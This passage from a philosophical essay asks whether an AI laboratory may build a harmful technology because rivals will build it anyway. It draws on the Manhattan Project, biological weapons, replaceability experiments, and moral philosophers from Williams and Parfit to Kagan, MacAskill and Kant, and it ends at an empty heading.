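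Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with a British team to work on the atomic bomb, left at the end of 1944. He later explained that he had joined because he believed only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one, and that he no longer had this reason to stay once he learned the Germans had given up trying to build one. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on these grounds before the bomb was used. Colleagues who stayed told him that they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, that it might save American lives in the war with Japan, or that leaving would damage their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July.

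Rotblat's reasoning and the fifth laboratory's both rely on a forecast that a rival will go ahead, though they differ slightly because Rotblat thought an Allied bomb would prevent harm. His forecast was sensible in 1939, wrong by the end of 1942, and known to be wrong by the end of 1944. By then, the project was continuing for other reasons.

The Manhattan Project helped create a rival Soviet program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing work on splitting uranium. He guessed that they were working on it in secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. Spies later passed American designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of an American one. Without any of this, the Soviet Union would probably still have built a bomb, but later.

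### Biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, then secretly enlarged its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

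The United States stopped and its main rival did more, so people who doubt the value of unilateral restraint can fairly cite this case. But the substitution rate depends on what the Soviet Union would have done if the Americans had continued, and there is little sign that it would have done less. The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s. Leading scientists contributed a good deal to its expansion by telling the government that new methods in molecular biology could produce better weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their work.

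If so, Soviet weapons were not replacements for American ones, and the American decision removed whatever danger the American programme had posed, including accidents and the spread of expertise. The decision also made the treaty possible, and more than 180 states have since joined it. Because the Soviets did not believe that the Americans had stopped, their expansion is weak evidence of how a government would have reacted to a halt that it could check.

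The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's advisers thought that germs were unreliable in war and that developing them further would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. This case is therefore weak evidence about technologies that are very valuable to whoever has them.

### Discoveries with more than one discoverer

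History supports scientists who say somebody else would soon have found the same thing. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and asked whether inventions were inevitable.

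Lists like this omit discoveries that only one person made, and nobody can list the ones that everyone missed. Even the discoveries on them usually had few discoverers. The sociologists Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, and only three had seven or more.

We can connect these numbers to *q*, the chance of being decisive. Suppose that many people might make a discovery within the next ten years, each with a small and independent chance, and that on average *m* of them would. If one of them holds back, the chance that nobody else makes it is about *e*^−*m*, where *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718:

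| Expected number of other discoverers | Chance that nobody else makes the discovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 7 | 0.09% |

The fifth laboratory would need to expect about seven other discoverers to get below its limit of 0.1 per cent. Somebody who expects two should not say the discovery is certain to happen without them. The expected number might well reach seven over fifty years rather than ten, so holding back would more often delay a discovery than prevent it.

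Physicists tried to use such a delay in 1939. Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish evidence that a chain reaction might be possible. The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring. Within days, German scientists had written to their government about the military uses of uranium. The following year, American physicists began withholding results, including Enrico Fermi's measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German researchers measured graphite too, but got a misleading result from impure samples and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the Germans, but they did not reproduce the withheld result even though they were working on the same problem at the same time.

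### Is technology inevitable?

A broader argument is that individual decisions hardly matter, because someone will develop a useful technology once it becomes feasible. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, Dafoe defends a moderate version. He thinks that technology only creates options, and that military and economic competition pushes societies to take them. Japan, for example, deliberately limited its technology for centuries, but an American fleet of steam-powered warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open to trade, and within fifteen years it was transforming itself to catch up.

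Dafoe adds that a breakthrough is likely only within a limited period. People understood important ideas behind neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student can try such ideas, so a breakthrough is unlikely to come much later than that. He also says that societies can fully offset an attempt to change their course, as Germany and Japan did when they returned to their earlier paths of economic growth after the Second World War.

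Social constructivists study how particular inventions came about. They find people with competing ideas and interests, many dead ends, and no early agreement about what a bicycle or an aeroplane should look like. They think "technology" is too vague an abstraction to cause anything. Critics of AI companies also argue that talking about human-level AI as if it were certain to come deprives citizens of a say in whether it does. Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of what they can change.

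The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Dafoe explains long trends across whole societies and his critics explain why one design won and another lost. Even if Dafoe is right that some society will eventually adopt any very useful technology, the fifth laboratory can infer little from that about the next five years. Japan's isolation lasted more than two hundred years before it failed. Dafoe himself accepts that people can influence how technologies develop, who develops them and what they are used for first.

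Forecasts that others will inevitably develop a technology have also been wrong. In 1963 President Kennedy said that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, though many more could build them. Sweden researched a bomb and then gave up the idea. Scientists have known since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 how they might try to clone a person, but nobody is known to have done it. In 1995, before any army had widely used lasers designed to blind soldiers, governments agreed to ban them.

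Examples of restraint are easier to find when a technology offers little to whoever goes first. Cloning a person would bring disgrace and little profit, and many countries without nuclear weapons can rely on an ally that has them. Restraint can also fail because of a single person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although most of his profession opposed it, and a court later sent him to prison. A laboratory that holds back should therefore expect that a rival is more likely to take its place when the reward is large, the rival can act alone and nobody would punish it. AI companies meet the first two conditions better than cloners do. Even so, a general belief in progress is not enough to show that a particular rival is 99.9 per cent likely to act.

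### People who know they can be replaced

Economists have also tested what people do when they believe someone else would cause the harm. Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

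Some participants decided alone about one mouse, and 46 per cent of them took the money. The others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which died if even one person took the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent of participants took the money, and every mouse in every group died. The harm in the groups was a threshold harm, like the one in the fifth laboratory's original example.

People's choices followed their beliefs about what the others would do. Seventeen participants expected nobody else in their group to take the money, and only one of them took it. On average, someone who put the chance of being decisive 10 percentage points higher was 8.4 points less likely to take the money. But about 18 per cent of those who thought they had no chance of saving the mice refused the money.

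Falk and Szech repeated the experiment with 481 other people, who could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, one person keeping the money was enough to cancel the group's entire €120 donation.

| | Kept the money | Groups whose donation went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each person decides alone | 39.7% | – |
| Groups of eight, all deciding at once | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
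| Groups of eight, deciding in turn | 72.1% | 2 of 30 |

When people decided in turn, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that an earlier member had kept it. By then they knew that giving it up would achieve nothing. The difference between the two kinds of group could be due to chance, but both clearly differed from people deciding alone.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman tested the argument in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* with a trading game for five buyers and five sellers. Each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The early trades were worth a few euros to the traders, but the last were worth only 20 cents between them. When each person could trade only once, refusing to trade reduced the total number of trades, and 16 per cent of traders attempted trades that brought tiny gains. In a larger market where each person could trade up to three times,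 32 per cent did. When any trader could serve the whole market, so that no one's refusal made a difference, 83 per cent did.

A few unscrupulous people could have caused this result by making most of the trades, so Ziegler and colleagues formed groups whose members all had similar moral attitudes. The donations disappeared just as completely in these groups. The researchers also told some traders that many people had traded at the same stage of an earlier session, and those traders then traded more. This is better evidence that beliefs about others affect trading than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the beliefs themselves.

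Bartling and Özdemir (2017), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people act more selfishly when another participant could make the same selfish choice in their place. People did so where no social norm applied, but not where a norm marked the selfish act as immoral. In the published version (2023), they conclude more cautiously that a clear norm can limit the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

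Ziegler and colleagues' traders had a norm against trading. They judged it about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but most of them did it anyway when they were replaceable. So disapproval alone does not stop people from using the excuse that somebody else will act if they don't. Disapproval may work better if people expect others to obey the norm, because they then have less reason to believe the excuse.

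An earlier experiment is also disputed. Falk and Szech found that 45.9 per cent of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, but 75.9 per cent would do so in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found the same difference and traced it to repetition, since people in the market had decided several times. This objection does not apply well to the later work. Falk and Szech's participants who decided alone hardly changed their choices when they chose again, and Ziegler and colleagues had people repeat individual decisions as often as market ones.

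These experiments involve small sums and strangers, so we cannot use them to predict what a government or a company will do. But they show that many people who would refuse to cause a harm on their own will help cause it once they think it will happen anyway.

### When the forecast makes itself true

That behaviour changes the facts that the forecast is about. In the charity experiment we can calculate the chance that all seven other members of a group would give up the money, if each chose independently at the observed rate:

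| | Kept the money | Chance that seven others all give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 39.7% | 2.9% |
| In a group, first time | 58.3% | 0.2% |
| In the same group, second time | 70.8% | 0.02% |

Seven people acting as if each were alone would probably still have cancelled the donation. But believing that others would keep the money cut the donation's chance of success to less than a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, and seeing the donation fail cut it by about the same factor again. Participants who said "somebody else will do it" were more likely to be right in the second round than in the first, because people had acted on that belief.

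The same can happen among developers. If a laboratory announces that the technology is inevitable, its competitors learn that it intends to proceed. They then have less reason to hold back, which makes the announcement more likely to come true. Investors and governments may also respond by funding the work. A credible statement that a laboratory is willing to stop has the opposite effect, because it raises its competitors' estimate of *q*. In the stag hunt described earlier, even an accurate forecast can therefore be a poor reason to treat the outcome as fixed.

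### Who makes the estimate

A laboratory that wants to proceed also has a motive to believe that others will. Falk and Szech (2016), in an earlier version of their paper, found that almost a third of participants would give up some money to have the excuse that their own choice was less decisive.

Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, show how little it takes to give people an excuse for a harmful choice. They surveyed 2,414 people in Germany about choices such as whether to fly from Munich to Paris or take a more expensive train that emits far less carbon dioxide. For a randomly selected fifth of participants, one choice was carried out, as a payment to the participant or a donation to a climate charity. Some people read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. Others read nearly the opposite, that their seat might stay empty and go to waste. In the preliminary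 results, both statements led people to choose the polluting option more often, and the statement about waste had the larger effect.

Falk and Szech's main experiment, however, offers some evidence that self-interest does not always distort the forecast, at least when €10 is at stake and people earn a little for guessing correctly. They paid 87 uninvolved people to guess how the groups in the charity experiment would behave, and the guesses were close to those of the participants, who had something to justify. The participants in the mouse experiment also tended to overestimate how much their own choices mattered. Half of them put the chance of being decisive at 10 per cent or more, when the rate at which people took the money implies about 0.2 per cent.

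An industry can end up with biased forecasts even if nobody in it deceives themselves. Suppose the true value of *q* is 0.5 per cent, and five honest laboratories estimate it at 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 5 per cent. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, only the laboratory with the lowest estimate proceeds. Because the other four are no longer in the industry, anyone who then asks the people building the technology whether it was inevitable will hear only from the laboratory whose estimate was ten times too low.

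A laboratory can reduce both problems by asking for estimates from people who gain nothing either way, including some who have decided not to take part. Before it starts, it can also write down what findings about its rivals would lead it to stop. By May 1945 everyone at Los Alamos knew there would be no German bomb, but few had ever agreed to leave if that became clear.

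## Whether an act that makes no difference can be wrong

If the fifth laboratory is right about its first two premises, it adds no harm at all. Its argument then depends on the fourth premise, that an act is permissible if it brings some benefit and adds no harm.

An act that makes no difference raises three questions whose answers can differ: whether the act is wrong, whether the person who does it deserves blame, and whether she owes anyone compensation. A doctor might give a patient the recommended drug and kill him because he has an allergy that nobody could have known about. Given all the facts, she should not have given him the drug, but she deserves no blame. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Most people think the hiker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the damage.

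### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist says that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone without his scruples, who would probably push the work along faster.

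George has a better case for accepting than the fifth laboratory has for proceeding, because he would slow the research down. Williams thinks a utilitarian must find it obvious that George should accept. He traces this to *negative responsibility*, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. Someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to mind whether George or his rival does the research.

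A utilitarian might try to avoid the conclusion by counting the guilt George would feel. Williams replies that if accepting was the right choice, this guilt would be irrational by the utilitarian's own standards, so it could carry little weight. His own objection is that George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and utilitarianism requires him to put that commitment aside because of what another man plans to do. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity and concludes that the utilitarian answer "would be wrong" in George's case.

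Williams does not conclude that people should always refuse. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but will free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denies that this is obvious.

Williams's argument gives the head of the fifth laboratory a reason to refuse if she has long campaigned against the technology, even though refusing would save nobody. But if her life's project is to build it, integrity seems to favour going ahead, and if she has no strong commitments, integrity gives her no guidance. Williams could answer that he never meant integrity as a test of which projects are good, and he says that these considerations do not solve the dilemmas on their own. Still, a reason that depends on the developer's biography gives weak protection to the people who would bear the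 loss of 1,000, and it gives them no claim to compensation. On blame, the argument mainly protects people who refuse. If George turns the job down and his rival does terrible work, Williams holds that the rival did it and that George did not make him do it.

### The bandits and the beans

Jonathan Glover answered Williams in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He discusses the resolve to take no part in evil even if it triumphs anyway, which he names after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. His main objection is that other people may suffer so that we can avoid taking part. He also doubts that a strong feeling against an act shows much about whether it is wrong, since an atheist who grew up going to church may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday. Glover thinks we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think the refusal was a mistake, because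 judging a person is different from judging an act.

He is equally worried about the excuse that somebody else would do it. He points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber at Belsen, so if the excuse is good, it is hard to see which acts it would not justify.

Glover tells a story to separate good versions of the excuse from bad ones. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's plate. The next week they have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. Together they eat all 10,000 beans, as before, and leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

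Glover's answer is the *principle of divisibility*. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice counts as causing a fraction of the harm that people do notice. If a hundred such acts together cause one noticeable loss, each causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit does a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred people, so he does as much harm as he did the week before. Glover does not discuss compensation, but the principle suggests that each bandit owes a hundred beans.

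The principle does not cover what Glover calls an absolute threshold, such as the number of votes a candidate needs to win. An extra vote for a candidate who has already won by thousands contributes nothing to the result. Likewise, if the harm is a threshold harm, the fifth laboratory's act does no harm at all on Glover's view, although dividing the loss of 1,000 by five would assign it 200. If the harm is additive, he would hold the laboratory responsible for all the harm its product adds, however hard that is to notice.

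Someone might object that the laboratory is acting unfairly. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of lecture notes, not doing one's part can be unfair even when it changes nothing and burdens nobody. Glover had argued that a man who stops pushing a car makes the others push harder, while a man who stays at home on election day puts no burden on other voters. The notes reply that unfairness is bad even without such a burden. This would count against a laboratory that took advantage of other people's restraint. But when all four of its competitors are developing the technology, there is no shared effort for the laboratory to shirk.

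Glover also rejects the question "what if everyone did that?" and looks instead for effects that the excuse leaves out. A chemist who takes a weapons job gives up useful research that the other applicants might never have done. His colleagues may come to think the work respectable. He can no longer campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite, and if he plans to work slowly, he has to live with constant deceit. Refusals can also encourage further refusals, in what Glover calls a spiral. He admits that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, these effects may not be enough to justify refusing. They should weigh more with the head of a well-known laboratory, whose choices other people notice. All these effects are ways of making a difference, so they count against the second premise but not the fourth.

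### Two gunmen

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) proposed that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit says that an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off, so neither gunman harms the man. It would be absurd to infer that neither acts wrongly, and Parfit listed this inference among several mistakes in "moral mathematics".

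Parfit limits the group to the smallest number of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. The man would have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is innocent, and the definition excludes him because X and Y would have been enough. If five laboratories are each determined to proceed whatever the others do, the harm would have been avoided only if all five had held back, so all five belong to the group and act wrongly.

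The result changes if the fifth laboratory proceeds only because the others will. Parfit describes a man whom X has poisoned and who will die painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that kills the dying man at once. Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him, so X alone is responsible and Y does what he should. Similarly, suppose that four laboratories are determined to proceed, and that the fifth would have held back if they had. The harm would not have happened if those four had acted differently, so on Parfit's definition they are the whole group. The fifth laboratory is outside it, even though it released the same product.

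This excuses exactly the altruistic developer who faces the puzzle. If all five laboratories are like this, any four of them would have been enough to prevent the harm, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit knew that such ties needed a further rule, and he gave one for people who help others. If a cart carrying water to thirsty men is already full, a latecomer has no reason to add his pint. A laboratory could likewise argue that it has no reason to stay out of a group that is already big enough to do all the harm.

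Four years later Parfit gave up the proposal in a draft paper, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing of the supposed mistake, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He holds there that the two gunmen together act wrongly but that neither does so individually, if we judge by what each should have done knowing all the facts. This is consistent, because several people can be strong together though each is weak.

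Blame is a separate matter for Parfit, and it depends on what the gunmen believed and intended. He considers three versions of the story:

- If they shot at the same time by coincidence, each believed that he was ending a life. Each is as much to blame as a successful murderer.
- If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, because it made the other man more likely to shoot.
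- If each was certain that the other would shoot, and they had no agreement, it depends on why they did it. Firing squads are like this.

As in the case of prior agreement, a laboratory that spent years telling investors and rivals that a race was unavoidable may have acted wrongly then, when its rivals could still have been persuaded to stop. By the time it develops the technology, doing so may make no difference, but the laboratory helped create that situation.

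In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) raises a difficulty for any view on which the group has a duty of its own. "I am not the group," he writes, and it is unclear how the group's duty should affect a member's decision. Parfit had argued in 1988 that only individuals make decisions, so each should follow the evidence about what her own act is likely to achieve. If there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back, and she loses nothing by holding back, she should hold back. The fifth laboratory loses 1 by holding back, so the slightest chance is not enough. If all five laboratories are certain, correctly, that the others will proceed, Parfit must accept that the group has done something terrible and that none of its members has acted wrongly.

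### The chance of making a difference

Kagan argues that such acts do make a difference, at least on average. He imagines a shopper who wonders whether buying a chicken causes more chickens to suffer. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who cannot tell whether her purchase will trigger an order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to be raised and killed, so on average her purchase adds one.

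Kagan denies that this is the same as assigning each person an equal share of the total. He argues that a person's share has no particular connection with what their own act changes. If all five laboratories proceed, the average harm per laboratory is 200. But the fifth laboratory knows that one developer is enough to cause the harm, so its chance of being decisive matters, not the average. On Kagan's approach, it acts wrongly if that chance is above the break-even figure of 0.1 per cent, but not if it is zero.

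The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and suppliers ignore small changes in demand. Suppose a wholesaler cuts its order by 1,000 birds only when weekly sales fall below 9,000, and sales nearly always stay between 9,800 and 10,200. One customer then has almost no chance of triggering the cut, whereas Kagan's method would suggest a chance of about one in a thousand. A defender of Kagan can reply that some wholesalers must be close to their limits, where one customer is more likely than average to matter, so a shopper who cannot tell whether her shop's wholesaler is one of them should still expect the average effect. This reply works better for shoppers than for developers, who usually know a good deal about their few competitors.

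Julia Nefsky raised a different objection in a reply to Kagan, also in 2011. In one of his examples, thousands of factories release particles that darken the sky, and nobody could see the effect of one factory's particles. Kagan argues that some particle must make the difference between a sky that looks clear and one that looks gloomy. Nefsky replies that the boundary may be vague, in which case no single particle makes that difference. She adds that even where there is a precise trigger, each person's chance of setting it off may be too small for the expected harm to outweigh what they gain.

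Nefsky holds that people can help bring something about without making a difference to it. An act can help if the outcome is not yet settled and might not happen because too few people act that way. If the other laboratories are undecided, the fifth helps prevent the harm by holding back, even if its restraint turns out to make no difference. But if they are certain to proceed, the harm can no longer be prevented, so holding back cannot help. Kagan and Nefsky disagree about shoppers and polluters, but neither gives the fifth laboratory a reason to hold back once it is known that its participation would add no harm.

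### Taking part in a wrong

Other philosophers hold that participating in a harm can be wrong even when it makes no difference. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, whatever difference each of them makes. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that the absence of any one crew would have changed almost nothing.

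One might object that Kutz makes people answerable for a state of mind that had no effect on the victims. He replies that accountability concerns relations between people, and that survivors can reasonably expect something from participants that they do not expect from strangers. That could include an apology or a contribution to repairing the damage, so his view bears on compensation as well as blame.

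Kutz's principle applies easily to an engineer inside one of the laboratories, who shares its aim and may be entirely replaceable. It is harder to apply to the fifth laboratory itself, because competitors have no joint project and each would be glad to see the others fail. Kutz also discusses harms that people cause without coordinating, such as pollution, but there he has to treat them as participants in a looser sense, because they share a way of life.

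Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. How complicit someone is depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly she contributed to it, how much her contribution mattered, and whether she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. She can be complicit even if her help was not essential to the wrong, as long as it might have been. They also think complicity can be justified. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, and so helped the killers too. Helping the killers was a reason to leave, but the refugees' need for food could outweigh it.

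A laboratory that builds and releases its own product commits the main act itself, so it is not an accomplice in this sense. A company that sells computing power to all five would be an accomplice. Being easy to replace would make it less complicit, but not innocent.

The essay in Butterflies and Wheels gives an example in which the person who commits the main act is replaceable. A group of young men comes across an old man alone, and one of them is determined to rob him. If another member of the group robs him instead, it would be absurd, according to the essay, to call that robber blameless. Most people would agree, but the robber presumably wanted the money and did not care about the victim. It is less clear how to judge someone who hated the robbery and took part only because it was certain to happen.

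### Causing what would have happened anyway

*Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) describes a beautiful lawn that will be ruined if enough people take a shortcut across it. A walker seems to have a reason to go round, because crossing contributes to the damage, but also seems to have none, because one more crossing changes nothing. One way to resolve this conflict is to deny that a cause has to make a difference. On a common account, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the result. If two gunmen shoot the same victim and either bullet would have killed him, each shot meets this test, because that bullet and the victim's position were enough without the other bullet.

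The fifth laboratory is a cause in this sense if its product does some of the damage. It is not a cause if the other four products have already done all the damage before the fifth reaches anyone. The test therefore distinguishes a developer who helps cause a harm from one who arrives too late to do so, which comparing total harm cannot do.

*You Just Didn't Care Enough* (Gunnemyr and Touborg, 2023) uses a related idea of causation to explain blame. On this account, a cause must be connected to its effect by a real process, and the effect's security must depend on the cause. A person is to blame for a bad outcome if it happened because she cared too little about it. In the paper's example, Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window to upset them, and the shock kills the husband. If she would have been horrified by his death, she is to blame for upsetting the couple but not for the death.

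On this account, two laboratories could release the same product and only one of them be to blame for the disaster. A laboratory that was indifferent to the loss of 1,000 clearly cared too little. One that would gladly have joined a halt, and went ahead only after careful inquiry showed that a halt was impossible, may have cared enough. But a laboratory that wanted the profit and accepted a convenient forecast without checking it would be harder to excuse, because it cared too little when it was deciding what to believe.

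In his 1988 draft, Parfit directly challenges the importance of causation. He holds that it does not matter morally which gunman killed the victim, since killing is wrong only if it shortens a life. He also points out that it can be hard to say who the killer is. In his example, Y poisons the water bottle of a man who is about to cross a desert, and Z then makes a hole in it, so the man dies of thirst without drinking the poison. Z seems to be the killer. Yet if Z made the hole to save the man from the poison, we would say that Z tried to save his life.

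Causation is harder to set aside when the question is compensation. If people owed compensation only when their act had left the victim worse off, each gunman could point to the other, and the dead man's family would have no claim against either. Each of the five laboratories could do the same. Courts have often rejected this reasoning. In 1920 the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a verdict against a railway whose fire had merged with another, and rejected the defence that the other fire might have destroyed the property anyway. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed women injured by a drug their mothers had taken to claim from several manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share, although the women could not prove which company had made the pills.

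Under an equal division, the fifth laboratory would owe 200 for a product that earned it 1. Like the hiker in the cabin, it could owe this even if it had done nothing wrong and deserved no blame. A laboratory that expected to pay would have a selfish reason to hold back. Holding back would not make the world better, but the other four would then owe 250 each, which would give them a stronger reason to reconsider.

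### Exposing people to danger without asking them

Many technologies create only a risk of harm, and some philosophers think that imposing a risk on people without their consent can wrong them even if nothing bad happens. In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek compares it to laying a trap on someone's path, which takes away a safe way to go whether or not anyone steps in it. If each developer has a duty not to impose such risks, the fifth laboratory to develop a technology is responsible for the danger of its own product and cannot excuse it by citing the dangers created by the other four.

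Such a duty might forbid too much, because every driver puts strangers at some risk. Its defenders can reply that drivers impose similar risks on one another, under common rules, in a system that benefits nearly everyone. A product that brings its maker a gain of 1 and exposes everyone else to a loss of 999.5 cannot be justified in that way.

Oberdiek's explanation has more trouble with the case of zero added harm. If the other four laboratories have already closed off every safe path, the fifth closes off nothing. A defender could say that each developer owes the duty separately. Reading a stranger's diary is wrong even if four other people have already read it, and we can explain why without finding any extra damage. This works well for privacy, but the comparison will seem weak to the many people who think risk matters because of the harm it may lead to. Compensation for the risk alone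 would also be hard to justify here, since the exposed people are no less safe than before.

If consent is what matters, though, the laboratory could ask for it. People who were sure the harm was coming anyway might agree to a fifth product in return for a share of the benefit.

### MacAskill's defence of replaceable work

William MacAskill uses this kind of hypothetical consent to defend working in harmful industries. His *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* describes Sophie, a graduate who could become an engineer at an oil company and give away much of her salary. If she turns the job down, another engineer will take it and will probably keep the money. As long as Sophie causes no more emissions than the other engineer would, nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill argues that the world's poorest people,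 if asked, would all tell Sophie to take it.

MacAskill accepts that the matter is harder when taking a job changes who suffers. A trader who speculates in wheat may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. If she does less harm in total, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, he compares her to a pilot who bombs an arms factory knowing that civilians will die, and the good she does must be much greater than the harm to justify it. Her gifts to charity do not settle every claim against her, because the people her trades ruined would have been safe without her, and money sent to others does not compensate them.

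MacAskill replies to Williams that many young people have no deep commitment against a particular industry, and that some commitments rest on a mistake. Someone who opposes oil companies because she cares about the climate may serve that concern better by working for one and funding climate work. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for his family's capitalist firm but did so to support Karl Marx, and Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them inefficient on purpose, and used the proceeds to save 1,200 Jews.

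Schindler's example is not enough to justify the fifth laboratory in proceeding. He reduced the harm by making fewer munitions and saving lives, whereas the laboratory would leave the whole loss of 1,000 in place and gain 1. MacAskill's reasoning would support proceeding if the laboratory gave that 1 to people in need, but if it kept the money, it would have no altruistic reason to proceed.

MacAskill limits his conclusion in several ways. He ranks careers without saying what anyone is obliged to do. He warns that people in such jobs may burn out, fail, or come to share their colleagues' values and stop giving. He also excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as those of hit men and concentration camp guards. Critics who think building dangerous AI is wrong in itself might put the fifth laboratory in the same category.

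That last exclusion matters for the fourth premise. A hit man can be as replaceable as an engineer, and his victim may be no worse off if someone else would have killed him anyway. MacAskill rules the job out partly for practical reasons, such as damage to the reputation of philanthropy, but he also sees strong moral reasons against it that do not depend on consequences. If he is right, an act can add no harm, bring some benefit and still be wrong, so the laboratory needs to explain why developing its product is more like taking the oil job than like killing for hire.

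Starting a laboratory also differs from taking a job. When Sophie accepts a post, somebody else does not get it, so there is one engineer either way. But unless the number of laboratories is limited, a new one replaces nobody, because the other four carry on as before. A laboratory would be in Sophie's position if a scheme issued exactly five licences and equally dangerous applicants were waiting for them.

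## Choosing as if others will choose the same way

The fifth laboratory considers only its own decision, and finds that changing it would not affect the outcome. Some philosophers and economists think it should choose as if it were setting a policy for every developer in its position. It would then compare two outcomes, one in which they all proceed and one in which they all hold back.

People defend choosing as if others will choose the same way on two grounds. On the moral view, everyone should follow the rule they would want everyone to follow, even if no one else does. On the evidential view, developers who think alike tend to choose alike, so each developer's choice is evidence of what the others will do. A laboratory can accept one view and reject the other, and the two lead to different decisions when one rival is certain to go ahead.

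### Kant's universal law

Immanuel Kant held in 1785 that we should act only on a maxim, or personal rule of action, that we could also will to be a universal law. A maxim can fail this test in two ways. Borrowing money on a false promise leads to what philosophers call a contradiction in conception, because the lie works only if people believe promises, and nobody would if everyone lied like this. Never helping anyone leads to a contradiction in the will, because a world where everyone did this is possible, but nobody who might need help could want it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) expresses both tests in formal logic and uses them to separate perfect duties, which allow no exceptions, from imperfect duties, which leave some latitude.

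The rule "I will build a harmful product because I gain from it" passes the test of conception, because we can easily imagine everyone following it. It seems to fail the test of the will, because few people could want to live in that world. But the fifth laboratory follows a narrower rule: "I will build the product if others will build it anyway." If all five laboratories follow this rule, they may all build the product or all hold back. A developer who approves of the rule while imagining that everyone holds back could still end up in a world where everyone builds.

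### Kantian equilibrium

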